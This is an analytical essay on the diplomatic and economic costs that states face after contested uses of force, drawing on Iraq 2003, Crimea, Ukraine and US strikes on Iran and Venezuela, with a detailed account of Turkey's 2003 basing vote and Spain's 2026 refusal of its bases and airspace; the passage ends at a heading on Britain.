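# What states pay abroad after contested uses of force: Iraq, Crimea, Ukraine and a possible strike on AI facilities

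## The law, the cases and what counts as a cost

When a government uses force abroad on disputed legal grounds, other governments and their publics sometimes react in ways that hurt it. They may close their bases to its aircraft, withhold troops and money, vote against it at the United Nations, expel it from organizations, cut trade with it or arm themselves against it. Researchers have studied these losses most closely for the United States after it invaded Iraq in 2003, and for Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded Ukraine on a much larger scale in 2022. American operations against Iran and Venezuela in 2025 and 2026 are newer cases. Scholars disagree about how large the losses were and whether they came from the breach of law, the failure of the war, or old friendships and rivalries. The dispute now matters in practice because strategists have begun to discuss attacks on a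 rival's artificial intelligence facilities, and a government considering such an attack would want to know beforehand what it might lose abroad.

### The ban on force and its two exceptions

Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter prohibits all member states from threatening or using force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any state, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter allows two exceptions.

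One is authorization by the Security Council, a body of fifteen states. The Council may find under Article 39 that a threat to the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order economic and diplomatic sanctions under Article 41 or, if it judges that sanctions would not be enough, military action under Article 42. In practice it authorizes willing states to use force, as it did in 1990 after Iraq occupied Kuwait.

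The other is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, or to help defend another, "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on this right must report to the Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

Most of the legal argument concerns attacks that have not happened yet. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that customary law (the unwritten rules that states follow as binding) lets a state strike first against an imminent attack, though the doctrine remains controversial. Lawyers usually take the wording of the test from a nineteenth-century dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed. The need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice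 of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some read "imminent" in terms of time, so that the attack must already be on its way. Others ask whether the defender has reached its last chance to stop an attack, even if the attack itself is further off. The second reading is much broader, and the United States and Israel seem to have relied on it when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A preventive strike, which targets a feared future threat that is not imminent, is unlawful on either reading.

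Governments sometimes also justify force as a way to rescue civilians from mass killing. According to D'Alessandra, most states and international lawyers accept such a rescue only when the Security Council has authorized it, though Britain argued for a narrow exception in 2018 over Syria.

A contested use of force is military action that many states consider illegal and that has neither UN Security Council authorization nor a widely accepted claim of self-defence.

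### Why the Council cannot punish a permanent member

Security Council decisions on anything beyond procedure need nine votes out of fifteen. According to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, a vote against by any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) defeats a resolution, but an abstention does not.

To punish an attacker, the Council must first find that it has breached the peace and then order sanctions, which all members must apply. An attacker with a permanent seat can veto both steps. It can also block its own suspension or expulsion, because the General Assembly, where all members sit and none has a veto, can take either step only if the Council recommends it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. The Assembly can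 debate a war and recommend measures, but it cannot order them. Under Article 12, it cannot even make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is exercising its functions over it, unless the Council asks for them.

That leaves punishment to individual states. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Illegal?*, an essay from the first weeks of the Iraq war, uses the legal term "horizontal enforcement" for this arrangement, in which there are no police and states that want the rules kept must act for themselves or for one another. After an act of aggression, D'Alessandra writes, all other states have a duty not to assist the aggressor, not to recognize its gains as lawful, and to cooperate by lawful means to end the aggression. A government that refuses an attacker the use of an airfield may therefore be carrying out a legal duty, and the attacker has to fly farther as a result. Just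 Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) lists economic sanctions, travel bans, overflight denials and non-forcible cyber measures among the common responses short of force.

### The cases

**Iraq, 2003.** On 17 March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a new Security Council resolution against Iraq. *UK, US and Spain won't seek vote on draft resolution* (UN News, 2003) reports that the British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, blamed one country's promise to veto any ultimatum. His French colleague, Jean-Marc de La Sablière, answered that most Council members opposed authorizing force. The invasion began two days later, with the declared purpose of ridding Iraq of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The coalition toppled Saddam Hussein's government within weeks but never found the stockpiles, and it kept troops in the country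 until 2011.

The United States based its legal claim on earlier resolutions, which its ambassador, John Negroponte, cited in a letter that the United Nations circulated as *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (2003). Resolution 678 had authorized force against Iraq in 1990. Resolution 687 had made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire in 1991. Resolution 1441 had found Iraq in "material breach" in 2002 and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Negroponte argued that because Iraq had not taken that opportunity, the ceasefire had lost its basis and the 1990 authorization had revived. The claim's weakness was political as much as legal, because a government that already has permission does not obviously need to spend weeks asking for it again. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay noted at the time that the failed request had undercut the claim.

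Most states rejected it. Sixty-eight countries and observers from outside the Council asked to speak in a two-day debate that March. The United Nations' *Security Council Concludes Two-Day Debate on Military Action in Iraq* records that a broad majority called the war a violation of the Charter. Russia called it an unprovoked breach of international law and France regretted that it had not been authorized, while Micronesia announced that it had joined the coalition. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, avoided the word "illegal" for more than a year, until a BBC interviewer pressed him in September 2004. "From the Charter point of view it was illegal," he replied, according to UN News' *Lessons of Iraq war underscore importance of UN Charter* (2004).

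Illegality may also come in degrees. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay described the invasion of Iraq as unlawful yet close to lawful in several respects. It pointed out that if a Security Council resolution had received nine votes in favour and a French veto, the legal defect would have looked merely technical. Negroponte believed that the vote would have been close. If other governments respond to how flagrant a breach looks, the consequences should vary even among cases that lawyers judge equally unlawful.

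**Crimea, 2014.** Russian troops took control of the Ukrainian peninsula at the end of February, after protests in Kyiv had driven out President Viktor Yanukovych. Crimea held a referendum on joining Russia on 16 March, and two days later Vladimir Putin announced the annexation. He called the vote an exercise of self-determination and, in a passage quoted in VoxUkraine's *Crimean secession* (2014), accused Western states of creating the precedent when they recognized Kosovo's secession from Serbia. He also claimed that Ukraine had no legitimate government left and that Crimea's residents had asked Russia for help, according to speech excerpts in *Die Rede Putins und Umfragen unter der russischen Bevölkerung zur Krim*, a collection by bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. The day before the referendum, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council draft resolution that urged states not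 to recognize the result. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained, as UN News' *UN Security Council action on Crimea referendum blocked* reported.

**Ukraine, 2022.** Russia invaded from several directions on 24 February. Putin cited Article 51, claiming to defend two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine that Moscow had recognized as states three days earlier. He also accused Ukraine of committing genocide against the people there. D'Alessandra calls the accusation baseless and cites it as an example of humanitarian language used as cover for aggression. Russia vetoed the Security Council's draft condemnation the next day, and the matter went to the General Assembly.

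**The American operations of 2025 and 2026.** In June 2025 American forces joined an Israeli campaign and bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The United States claimed that the strikes were part of an armed conflict with Iran that was already under way. Lawyers disagreed about whether the threat was imminent. Britain said it had taken no part, but did not say whether the strikes were lawful.

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump then struck a deal with the vice president, Delcy Rodríguez. D'Alessandra counts the operation among the campaigns in which the Trump administration has ignored or contested the law on when states may use force.

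On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a far larger campaign against Iran, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in their first salvo. In a letter of 10 March, the United States claimed to be defending both itself and Israel. D'Alessandra, writing a month into the war, found no evidence that an Iranian attack had been imminent. Allied governments either supported the American aim or noted that they had not taken part.

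### What an imposed cost is

An imposed cost is a loss that a state suffers because of how other states or publics react to its use of force. It excludes losses from the war itself. By the end of March 2026 the Iran campaign was reportedly costing American taxpayers billions of dollars a day, and at least thirteen American service members had died. The United States would have suffered those losses even if every government had approved of the campaign. The rise in oil prices after the fighting closed air and sea routes is also excluded, because it resulted from the war and Iran's retaliation, not from a third state's reaction to the attack.

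The two kinds of loss get mixed up in the accounts. If an ally refuses the use of a base, the attacker burns more fuel on longer flights, and the extra fuel appears in its military budget although the ally's government caused the expense. If allies keep their soldiers at home, the attacker sends more of its own, and some of its casualties then count as imposed costs too. No defence ministry publishes figures that separate these losses, so an analyst has to estimate the share caused by other states' decisions.

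Every such estimate depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. For sanctions or a lost membership, the natural comparison is with a world in which the state never used force. Allied money has to be compared with the same war under a Council mandate, because nobody contributes to a war that does not take place. The money that allies did not give for Iraq in 2003 counts as a cost only if they would have given it with authorization.

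Suppose, with invented figures, that allies contributed $5 billion to an unauthorized war. If they would have contributed $20 billion with a mandate, the lack of one cost the attacker $15 billion. If they would have contributed $5 billion either way, because they could not afford more or thought the war was foolish, the lack of a mandate cost the attacker nothing. The attacker's accounts would show the same $5 billion contribution in both cases.

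La Sablière's stated objection to invading Iraq in March 2003 was that most Council members thought force illegitimate while weapons inspections were still producing results. If the Council had authorized the invasion, its members would have changed their minds about the war, and some of the extra money would have followed from that change rather than from the resolution. So even a good estimate of the missing contributions would probably overstate what the legal permission alone was worth.

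### Kinds of cost, and what the evidence can show

The losses fall into eight kinds, and each leaves a different sort of trace.

| Kind of cost | Main evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases and transit | Cabinet and parliamentary decisions, military records | Who refused, when, and on what stated ground | Whether a mandate would have changed the answer |
| Allied troops and money | Records of contributions | Exact numbers and sums | The size of the shortfall, which needs a counterfactual |
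| Public opinion | Repeated surveys, elections | How far and how fast views moved | Whether any government acted on them |
| Votes | UN roll calls | Who objected in public | Whether the objectors would pay anything to enforce their view |
| Memberships | Decisions of organizations | That a state lost a seat | What the seat was worth |
| Sanctions | Legal texts, trade data, economic models | Which dealings became illegal and how trade moved | How the economy would have grown without them |
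| Rearmament by others | Defence budgets, treaty accessions | Dates and amounts | How much governments had already planned |
| Credibility | Experiments, later negotiations | How people judge a state that broke the rules | Whether governments then discount its word on other matters |

The most interesting facts in the table are hard to establish. Lost credibility could matter more than everything else listed, but nobody can observe it directly. Roll-call votes are exact but provide little evidence about consequences.

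Official explanations need careful reading because a government may cite the law for a refusal it made for domestic reasons, or keep quiet about a breach that its own lawyers recognize. Just Security's article gives an example of the second, arguing that Canada and the European allies had strong reasons to hold back criticism over Iran in February 2026, because President Trump had threatened opponents with tariffs and worse, and Europe still depended on American defence against Russia. An ally's silence in those conditions may reflect approval of the strikes or fear of retaliation, and its statements alone don't show which.

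## Theories of why violators pay and why the strongest may not

Punishing a violator hurts the punisher too. A trade ban costs exporters on both sides money, and a government that closes its airfields to an ally puts the alliance at risk. A theory of why violators face consequences therefore has to explain why other governments would punish them despite the harm to themselves. Doubts about whether the strongest states face consequences start from the same problem.

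### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

In his 2008 book *How International Law Works*, the American legal scholar Andrew Guzman assumed that states are selfish and attach no value to law as such, and argued that three mechanisms can still make a violation harm the state that commits it. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson 2009) sets out this argument and explains why the mechanisms leave so many violations unpunished.

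Reciprocity means that other states stop keeping the rule towards the violator. This works for trade concessions, which a partner can withdraw, but it hardly works for the ban on force, because a government that objects to an invasion gains nothing by invading somebody itself. The nearest equivalent is slower, in that other states may cite the breach as a precedent, as Putin cited Kosovo when he annexed Crimea.

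Retaliation, such as sanctions, is another kind of penalty. Guzman thought it worked mainly between two states, because it also hurts the state that retaliates, and in a larger group each member would rather leave it to the others.

Guzman put most weight on reputation. A state that breaks its commitments is trusted less and finds fewer partners for later agreements. In his formula, a state complies if the reputational gain from complying is larger than its other gains from violating. In matters of war, this condition often fails. The other gains are large when a government believes its security is at stake. A state that everyone already distrusts has little reputation left to lose, and one that wants to look tough, or loyal to an ally, may think the breach improves its standing. Guzman himself concluded that reputation only puts "a thumb on the scale".

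His theory does suggest why governments offer legal arguments that few lawyers accept. If a rule is unclear, observers learn less about a state when it seems to break the rule, so its reputation suffers less. The American claim in 2003 that the 1990 authorization had revived could therefore be useful without persuading most states. The theory also assumes that a bad record on using force affects a state's other dealings, which researchers dispute.

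### What authorization tells other states

Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) examines why powerful states involve international organizations (IOs) in their wars. A superpower can usually fight without the help of these organizations, which slow it down and attach conditions. Yet the United States obtained an endorsement from the Security Council, NATO or both for nearly every intervention between 1990 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

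His explanation is that the Council gives information to two audiences. Foreign leaders want to know whether the attacker will stop at its stated aim. Delay and scrutiny are a greater burden for a state with wider ambitions, so accepting them is some evidence of limited aims. Foreign publics know little about distant conflicts and want a quick way to judge whether an attack is justified and what it will lead to. Approval from a body whose members have very different interests gives them useful evidence. Thompson borrows the reasoning from studies of the United States Congress, in which a committee with varied members gives the whole chamber more credible advice than a committee of enthusiasts. A "coalition of the willing" is a poor substitute for the Council because its members agreed with the attacker before they joined.

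An attacker without an endorsement faces what Thompson calls "active" sanctions, which are meant to obstruct the operation itself, and "passive" sanctions, which frustrate the attacker over the following years. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a chemical plant in Sudan that Washington linked to al-Qaeda. A senior White House official told Thompson that the strike had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place".

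The Council's endorsement is informative only if the Council can refuse it, so asking for one is risky. Other states learn more from a failed request than from no request. Hendrickson and Tucker's *The Sources of American Legitimacy*, an essay written eighteen months after the invasion of Iraq, quotes a State Department official who concluded in March 2003 that the United States should never again get caught in a "diplomatic choke point" at the Council or in NATO.

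In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, Voeten (2005) also doubts that the Council's influence comes from law or morality. Since the 1991 Gulf War, states have behaved as if failing to win its approval would harm them, which he attributes to a demand for political reassurance about the consequences of a war. The political scientist Ian Hurd gives more weight to belief in the Council's right to decide. *Legitimacy and the US-led Invasion of Iraq*, a student essay published by E-International Relations, quotes his argument that when many governments share such a belief, it affects even those that don't, because they must reckon with those that do.

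If Thompson and Voeten are right, an unauthorized war with clearly limited aims and good prospects of success should lose little foreign help, because other governments already have the reassurance they want. Hurd's theory implies that such a war should still lose some help.

### Resistance to frightening power

Other theorists explain resistance by fear. In Kenneth Waltz's balance-of-power theory, states resist any power that grows too large, by arming themselves or forming alliances. In Stephen Walt's revision, balance-of-threat theory, states also judge a strong power's intentions by its behaviour, and resist when it frightens them. On this view, an illegal attack can provoke resistance because it reveals what the attacker is willing to do, and an equally alarming lawful attack would have the same effect.

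No military alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War, and writers such as Walt and Robert Pape looked for milder resistance. They used the term soft balancing for states' use of diplomacy, trade and international institutions to obstruct a stronger state. Walt warned that successful coordination of this kind could prepare the way for larger shifts against American power. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, found examples in other powers' coalitions inside the United Nations over Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. He thought these powers had avoided arms races and alliances because none of them feared for its existence as a sovereign state.

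### The case that a dominant state is largely exempt

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth of Dartmouth College opposed the Bush administration's foreign policy, and in 2003 they began a paper to show that the main theories of international relations counted against it. They could not make the argument work and instead wrote a book, *World Out of Balance* (2008), that reached the opposite conclusion. They examined four supposed constraints on American security policy and judged all of them weak: balancing by other powers, economic interdependence, the need for a good reputation in institutions, and the need to follow the rules to be seen as legitimate. They argued that such constraints generally stop working once one state holds a large enough share of the world's power.

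In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) argue that an action counts as balancing only if the state would not have taken it against a less powerful United States. They also look for simpler explanations of the opposition over Iraq.

- **Germany.** Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was heading for defeat in the 2002 election and needed left-wing voters who opposed war. He refused to support an invasion even if the Security Council authorized it.
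- **Russia.** Saddam Hussein's government had offered the oil company Lukoil a contract worth some $12 billion, and Iraq owed Russia about $8 billion. Putin kept his options open until France and Germany took the lead, which made opposition cheap for him.
- **France.** President Jacques Chirac expected a long, bloody occupation that would feed terrorism. He also wanted to regain the initiative in the European Union from Schröder, and French voters liked leaders who stood up to Washington.

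If Schröder meant what he said, a Council resolution would not have brought German support, so the lack of one does not explain Germany's absence from the coalition.

Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, add that American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups, so most states had no reason to resist. They saw what others called soft balancing as ordinary diplomatic friction. Alexander Korolev later disputed the claim that no balancing had occurred, describing Putin's foreign policy as hard balancing against the United States. He argued that six conditions together would rule out such balancing, and that the existing order met only one of them.

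Brooks and Wohlforth's conclusion covers only systemic constraints, which they define as those that operate across the international system generally. They exclude reactions to a particular issue, such as a parliament's refusal to allow transit for one war. A government could therefore accept the book's argument and still expect to lose the use of an airfield.

### What stands in the way of punishment

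Even a government that wants to punish a great power faces several obstacles. Thompson's 2009 article analyzes them using a game with three players: a possible violator, a strong state that might punish it, and a third state that represents everyone else.

The violator moves first. If it complies, it loses *c*, the inconvenience of keeping the rule. If it breaks the rule, the strong state can ignore the breach and lose *v*, or punish it, in which case the strong state loses *m* and the violator loses *s*. The third state then supports or opposes the punishment. If it supports the punishment, it loses *u*, the embarrassment of backing an action that others may call unlawful. If it opposes the punishment, it loses *z*, the harm the strong state can do to it through trade, aid or military assistance, and the strong state also loses *p* in political trouble.

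Thompson solves the game from the last move backwards. The third state supports the punishment if *u* is smaller than *z*. The strong state punishes if it expects support and *v* is greater than *m*, or if it expects opposition and *v* is greater than *m* + *p*. The violator complies if it expects punishment and *s* is greater than *c*.

An attacker can be in either of the first two roles. In 2003 the United States claimed to be enforcing Council resolutions against Iraq, which made it the punisher, and *p* was the loss that other states imposed on it for acting without their approval. A strong state can reduce that loss by offering other states benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that *u* is 6, *z* is 4 and *p* is 15. The third state will oppose the action, because it loses less by opposing. If the strong state offers it a benefit worth 3, the third state does better by supporting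 the action, and the strong state gives up 3 to avoid losing 15.

If most governments regard the attacker as the violator, someone else must punish it. When the violator is the United States, *m* is large because it can retaliate, and the leverage that makes *z* high instead works in its favour. The limits usually cited in the US case are easier to weigh one by one.

**The veto.** A permanent member that vetoes a Council resolution blocks mandatory sanctions and denies its opponents the Council's confirmation that a breach took place. Thompson argues that institutions make punishment politically easier by providing such confirmation and helping states agree on a response. A General Assembly vote can partly replace the Council's confirmation, since even a weak institution can give governments something to coordinate around.

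**The dollar and the American market.** Banks worldwide borrow, lend and settle trade in dollars, and most large dollar payments pass through banks subject to American law. The US government can shut a foreign bank out of that system, and no other government can do anything comparable to American banks. The size of the American market gives the United States a similar advantage. If a country sends a fifth of its exports to the United States and supplies a fiftieth of American imports, a halt in trade forces it to find new buyers for a fifth of its exports, while the United States has to replace a fiftieth of its imports. Private buyers can use the same imbalance without any official decision, as American consumers tried to do when they boycotted French goods in 2003.

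**Allies' dependence on American protection.** Fear of losing protection may explain the muted allied reaction to the strikes on Iran in February 2026. But dependence does not guarantee obedience. Brooks and Wohlforth recall that in the decade after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, France left NATO's military command and the main European allies gave no help in Vietnam, though all of them relied on the United States against the Soviet Union. Over time, dependence can also lead allies to act more independently. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, whom they cite, thought this was happening because allies feared that the United States would abandon them. If so, an ally that rearms after an American war may be protecting itself against American withdrawal, not penalizing the United States for the war.

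**Free-riding among sanctioners.** When a state punishes a breach of the ban on force, every state that wants the ban to survive benefits, but only the punisher bears the burden. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma. He thinks it is less hopeless than Guzman believed, because a state may punish to build a reputation for toughness, to satisfy its own voters, or because it values a rule enough to act alone. The events of early 2003 also suggest that opposition becomes less risky as others join. Chirac risked less because Germany and Turkey had already defied Washington, and Putin risked less because Chirac had joined them. Opposition can therefore stay small for a long time and then grow quickly.

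**The power to punish critics.** Condoleezza Rice, then the American national security adviser, reportedly summed up policy after the invasion of Iraq as "punish France, ignore Germany, and forgive Russia". American threats against Spain in 2026 are a recent use of the same power. Rice's phrase also shows the limit of that power, since Washington needed Russian cooperation on intelligence and nuclear arms, and punishing all three governments at once would have hurt it more than punishing one.

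### Why a sole superpower may still need legitimacy

Martha Finnemore, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (2009) why a sole superpower so often fails to get its way despite having far more material power than any other state. She describes three social mechanisms that limit it. First, it needs others to accept its power as rightful, and they can withhold that acceptance. Second, it usually seeks acceptance by building institutions and rules, which it then cannot fully control. Third, it must at times pretend to follow those rules when it does not, and too much open hypocrisy destroys the acceptance. An essay quoted in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) adds that American hypocrisy matters more because most of the world lives within an order that the United States built.

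Finnemore is partly answering a different question from Brooks and Wohlforth. As Brooks and Wohlforth would expect, other states did not stop the United States from invading Iraq. Thompson observes that the United States then had considerable difficulty finding partners for peacekeeping and reconstruction, which is the kind of failure that interests Finnemore. This doesn't prove her right, however, because governments had an obvious reason to keep their soldiers out of a violent country, whatever they thought of the war's legitimacy.

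### How far Russia and China share the protection

Russia and China also have the veto, but their other protections are weaker or different.

Other countries' banks do not depend on Russia's currency. Russia itself relied on foreign currencies, which allowed Western governments to freeze much of its central bank's reserves in 2022. Its main economic protection was the energy it sold to Europe, which made sanctions more expensive for Europeans. Few of the states that objected to the invasion of Ukraine relied on Russian troops for their defence. By Brooks and Wohlforth's reasoning, Russia should get little exemption because it lacks the concentration of power on which the exemption depends.

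China is better protected because it is a leading trading partner of many of the countries that would have to sanction it. Sanctions would badly hurt their own economies, and China can punish a smaller critic by refusing to buy its goods. But China restricts the movement of money across its borders, so the yuan gives it far less leverage than the dollar gives the United States. It also has few allies that would keep quiet to preserve Chinese protection.

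The largest difference is who can lead the punishment. Thompson notes that a dominant state may enforce a rule alone if its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, and that its enforcement helps other states. The United States could play that role against Russia and might do so against China. When the United States is the violator, a coalition of middling powers has to overcome the sanctioners' dilemma without the most capable enforcer.

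### Three accounts and what each predicts

The dispute over American standing after the invasion of Iraq includes three explanations of why states suffer consequences abroad for contested uses of force. Hendrickson and Tucker defend the illegality account, which holds that they do so because they broke the law on force. They trace the legitimacy of American power after 1945 to four sources: its commitment to international law, consultation with allies, a reputation for moderation, and success in keeping peace and prosperity among the advanced democracies. They argue that the invasion damaged all four.

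They were answering the commentator Robert Kagan, who argued that Western countries had accepted American power because it protected them from the Soviet Union, and that the law had little to do with it. His argument is a version of the alignment account, which holds that reactions follow friendships, rivalries and dependence.

Hendrickson and Tucker's essay also offers some support for the outcomes account, on which states face consequences for failure and visible harm. They write that overwhelming victory in 1991 set aside most sceptics' doubts, that nothing similar happened after 2003, and that the failure to find weapons of mass destruction and the growing disorder further weakened the American case.

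The accounts are hard to separate because governments act on forecasts. Chirac opposed the Iraq war before it began, which looks like a reaction to illegality, but one of his reasons was that he expected the occupation to go badly. If Thompson and Voeten are right, the accounts overlap even more, since the Security Council's refusal to authorize a war is itself a warning about the consequences. The most useful cases are those where the accounts predict different outcomes, such as an unlawful attack that succeeds quickly or a lawful war that drags on. Dependent allies also provide a test, because if they penalize their protector, alignment cannot be the whole explanation.

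| Account | When the cost arrives | What determines its size | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegality | At the start of the attack or when the Council refuses permission, and it persists even if the war succeeds | How flagrant the breach is | A wide range of states, including friends of the attacker and states with no stake in the war |
| Outcomes | Mostly later, as bad news accumulates, though governments may react early to a failure they expect; quick success reduces it | Deaths, duration, visible harm and whether the stated reasons prove false | Publics everywhere, neighbours that suffer the effects, and partners that had at first supported the war |
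| Alignment | At once, along lines that observers could have drawn before the attack, with little change afterwards | Each state's earlier relations with the attacker and its dependence on it | Rivals and states that can afford to object, while dependent allies stay quiet |

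## Decisions on bases and transit: Turkey in 2003, Spain and Britain in 2026

Armed forces that fight far from home need other countries' runways, ports and airspace, and they usually have to ask for access before the fighting starts. Refusals are therefore among the first consequences an attacker faces abroad. The dates of these decisions are easier to establish than the motives. Turkey's refusal in 2003 is better documented than most, with a record of the votes, the offers of money and several competing motives.

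### The Turkish vote of 1 March 2003

The United States planned to attack Iraq from Kuwait in the south and through Turkey in the north. According to the Congressional Research Service's May 2003 report *Iraq*, Washington reportedly first asked to bring more than 80,000 troops into Turkey, and Ankara offered to take 15,000. The resolution that reached the Turkish parliament would have admitted 62,000 troops, 255 warplanes and 65 helicopters for six months.

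In return the United States offered $6 billion, $2 billion in military aid and $4 billion in economic aid. Turkey could have used the economic aid to support $24 billion in loan guarantees, which would have let it borrow privately at lower interest, and it would have received an $8.5 billion bridge loan in the meantime. The money mattered to Turkey because it was recovering from its worst recession in fifty years and had heavy debt payments due in 2003. Press reports of its opening demands ranged from $32 billion to $92 billion.

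On 1 March, 533 of parliament's 550 members were present. The resolution, which would have let the American army in, needed an absolute majority of those present, or 267 votes. It received 264, with 250 against and 19 abstentions. More members voted for it than against it, but under the Turkish rule an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

The governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) held 363 seats and could have passed the resolution alone. Its leaders allowed a free vote, while the opposition Republican People's Party voted against as a bloc. Three ministers opposed the resolution, although the cabinet had sent it to parliament unanimously. The Congressional Research Service counted 99 AKP members voting against. That number is the party's 363 seats minus the 264 votes in favor, so it probably includes members who abstained or stayed away.

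### What moved the Turkish deputies

Ahmet Necdet Sezer, Turkey's president and a former chief judge of its Constitutional Court, gave the legal reason for refusing. Article 92 of the constitution required "international legitimacy" before parliament could admit foreign troops. Sezer argued that Resolution 1441 did not meet this requirement and that a new resolution specifically authorizing force would. The Turkish press covered his opinion widely.

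In a Pew Research Center survey from late 2002, Turks opposed letting American forces use Turkish bases against Iraq by 83 per cent to 13. By the time parliament voted, Turkey's ambassador in Washington put opposition to the war at 95 per cent, and more than 50,000 people demonstrated outside parliament on the day of the vote. American ships loaded with equipment had been waiting off the coast since before the government submitted its resolution, and Turkish newspapers treated them as proof that Washington took approval for granted.

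Turkey's war with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) had killed 30,000 people between 1984 and 1999, and many in the AKP also feared that a new war in Iraq would end in an independent Kurdish state there, which Turkey's own Kurds would want to copy. The party's Kurdish members reportedly feared that Turkish troops would use the American invasion as cover to attack Kurds across the border. Many of the party's religious members and supporters believed that the United States was determined to wage war on Muslims.

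The army did not publicly support the resolution until after the vote, when it was too late to change the result. At a meeting of the National Security Council on 28 February, AKP leaders wanted the commanders to back the deployment, but the commanders declined. They may have wanted a party they distrusted as Islamist to take the blame alone, or they may have assumed that a party with two-thirds of the seats would win without their help. On 4 March the chief of staff, General Hilmi Ozkok, announced that the armed forces had agreed with the resolution. Some members of parliament then said they would change their votes if it came back to parliament.

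Deputies who would change their votes after hearing from a general were not voting on constitutional grounds. In early February the same parliament had agreed to let about 3,500 American personnel upgrade Turkish bases. On 19 March, two days after Washington gave up on a new Security Council resolution, parliament voted 332 to 202 to open Turkish airspace to American warplanes. Allowing overflight was a much smaller favour than hosting 62,000 soldiers, but the vote still suggests that the law was not most deputies' main concern.

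The lack of a Council resolution could still have decided the result. The motion fell three votes short, and a resolution would very likely have won over three members by removing Sezer's objection and giving hesitant members a way to justify a yes vote to their voters. So the refusal was probably a consequence of going to war without authorization, even though most of the 250 opponents had other reasons. Party discipline, or a statement of support from Ozkok a week earlier, would probably also have changed the result.

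### The missing northern front

The US Army had planned to open the northern front with its Fourth Infantry Division. After the vote, about 36 ships carrying the division's equipment left the Turkish coast for Kuwait. Turkey opened its airspace without conditions on 21 March. It was the last NATO member to do so, and even France and Germany, which strongly opposed the war, had granted access to theirs. The Americans then flew paratroopers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade across Turkey into northern Iraq, a far lighter force than they had planned.

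Without a threat from the north, Saddam Hussein could move infantry and Republican Guard units to defend Baghdad and the south. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told a House committee on 27 March that the war would be closer to ending if the United States had an armoured force in northern Iraq. He had led much of the effort to win Turkey's cooperation and had reason to be disappointed. The Iraqi government collapsed within weeks, so the missing front can have made only a modest difference to the conventional campaign.

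The effect on what came next may have been larger. At first the United States had too few troops in the north to keep Kurdish fighters out of the oil city of Kirkuk. The fighters entered on 10 April, three days before American armour arrived. Turkish officials had said that a Kurdish advance on Kirkuk would make them send in their own army. Secretary of State Colin Powell calmed them by promising American troops and inviting Turkish military observers. It is unclear whether a full division in the north would have made the long occupation easier.

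Washington withdrew its aid offer once the war had begun without a northern front. President George W. Bush then asked Congress for $1 billion for Turkey, enough to support up to $8.5 billion in loans. Congress approved it in April, after the House defeated an amendment to remove the money as punishment for Turkey's refusal. Allies often charge for access, and the United States, though it lost a northern front, spent $5 billion less on aid than it had offered. Yasar Yakis, Turkey's foreign minister during the talks, later admitted that his government had thought the Americans could not do without Turkey and had bargained for too long.

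### Spain closes its bases and its airspace

The United States has used two bases in southern Spain since 1953, an air base at Morón and a naval base at Rota. Both are convenient stops on the way to the Middle East. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, refused to let American forces use either base for the campaign.

His foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, soon gave a legal reason. Gândul's *„Spania e teribilă”. Cum s-a răzbunat Trump pe Spania*, a Romanian news report, reports him as saying that the bases could not be used for anything outside Spain's agreement with the United States or the UN Charter. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, then claimed that Spain had agreed to cooperate. The defence minister, Margarita Robles, denied it the next day, according to KIOS's *A rift between Spain and Trump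 widens over Spanish opposition* (2026). She was still in a meeting with the American ambassador when Leavitt made the claim.

On 30 March Robles confirmed that Spain had also closed its airspace, and she called the war "profoundly illegal and profoundly unjust". *Spain says it has closed its airspace to U.S. planes* (Naishadham, 2026) also reports her saying that the American military had known this from the very beginning. The public learned of the closure a month into the war, but it may have been as old as the refusal of the bases. The closure did not cover emergencies, according to *Spain closes airspace to US planes involved in Iran war*, a Reuters dispatch published by Dunya News.

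Spanish ministers kept to the legal reason more consistently than the Turkish deputies had. Albares, Robles and the economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, all gave it on separate occasions. But Sánchez led a left-wing minority government and had been one of Europe's loudest critics of Israel's war in Gaza. His speech on 4 March went beyond the Charter, rejecting the idea that the world can solve its problems only through "conflicts and bombs". The conservative Popular Party, the main opposition, supported the American and Israeli campaign. If it had been in office, it would probably have opened the bases, even though the same Charter would have applied.

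A Council resolution would have met the test that Albares set. Sánchez might still have refused, since his slogan was "No to the war" and he did not limit it to unauthorized wars.

### Britain refuses, then allows part of the request

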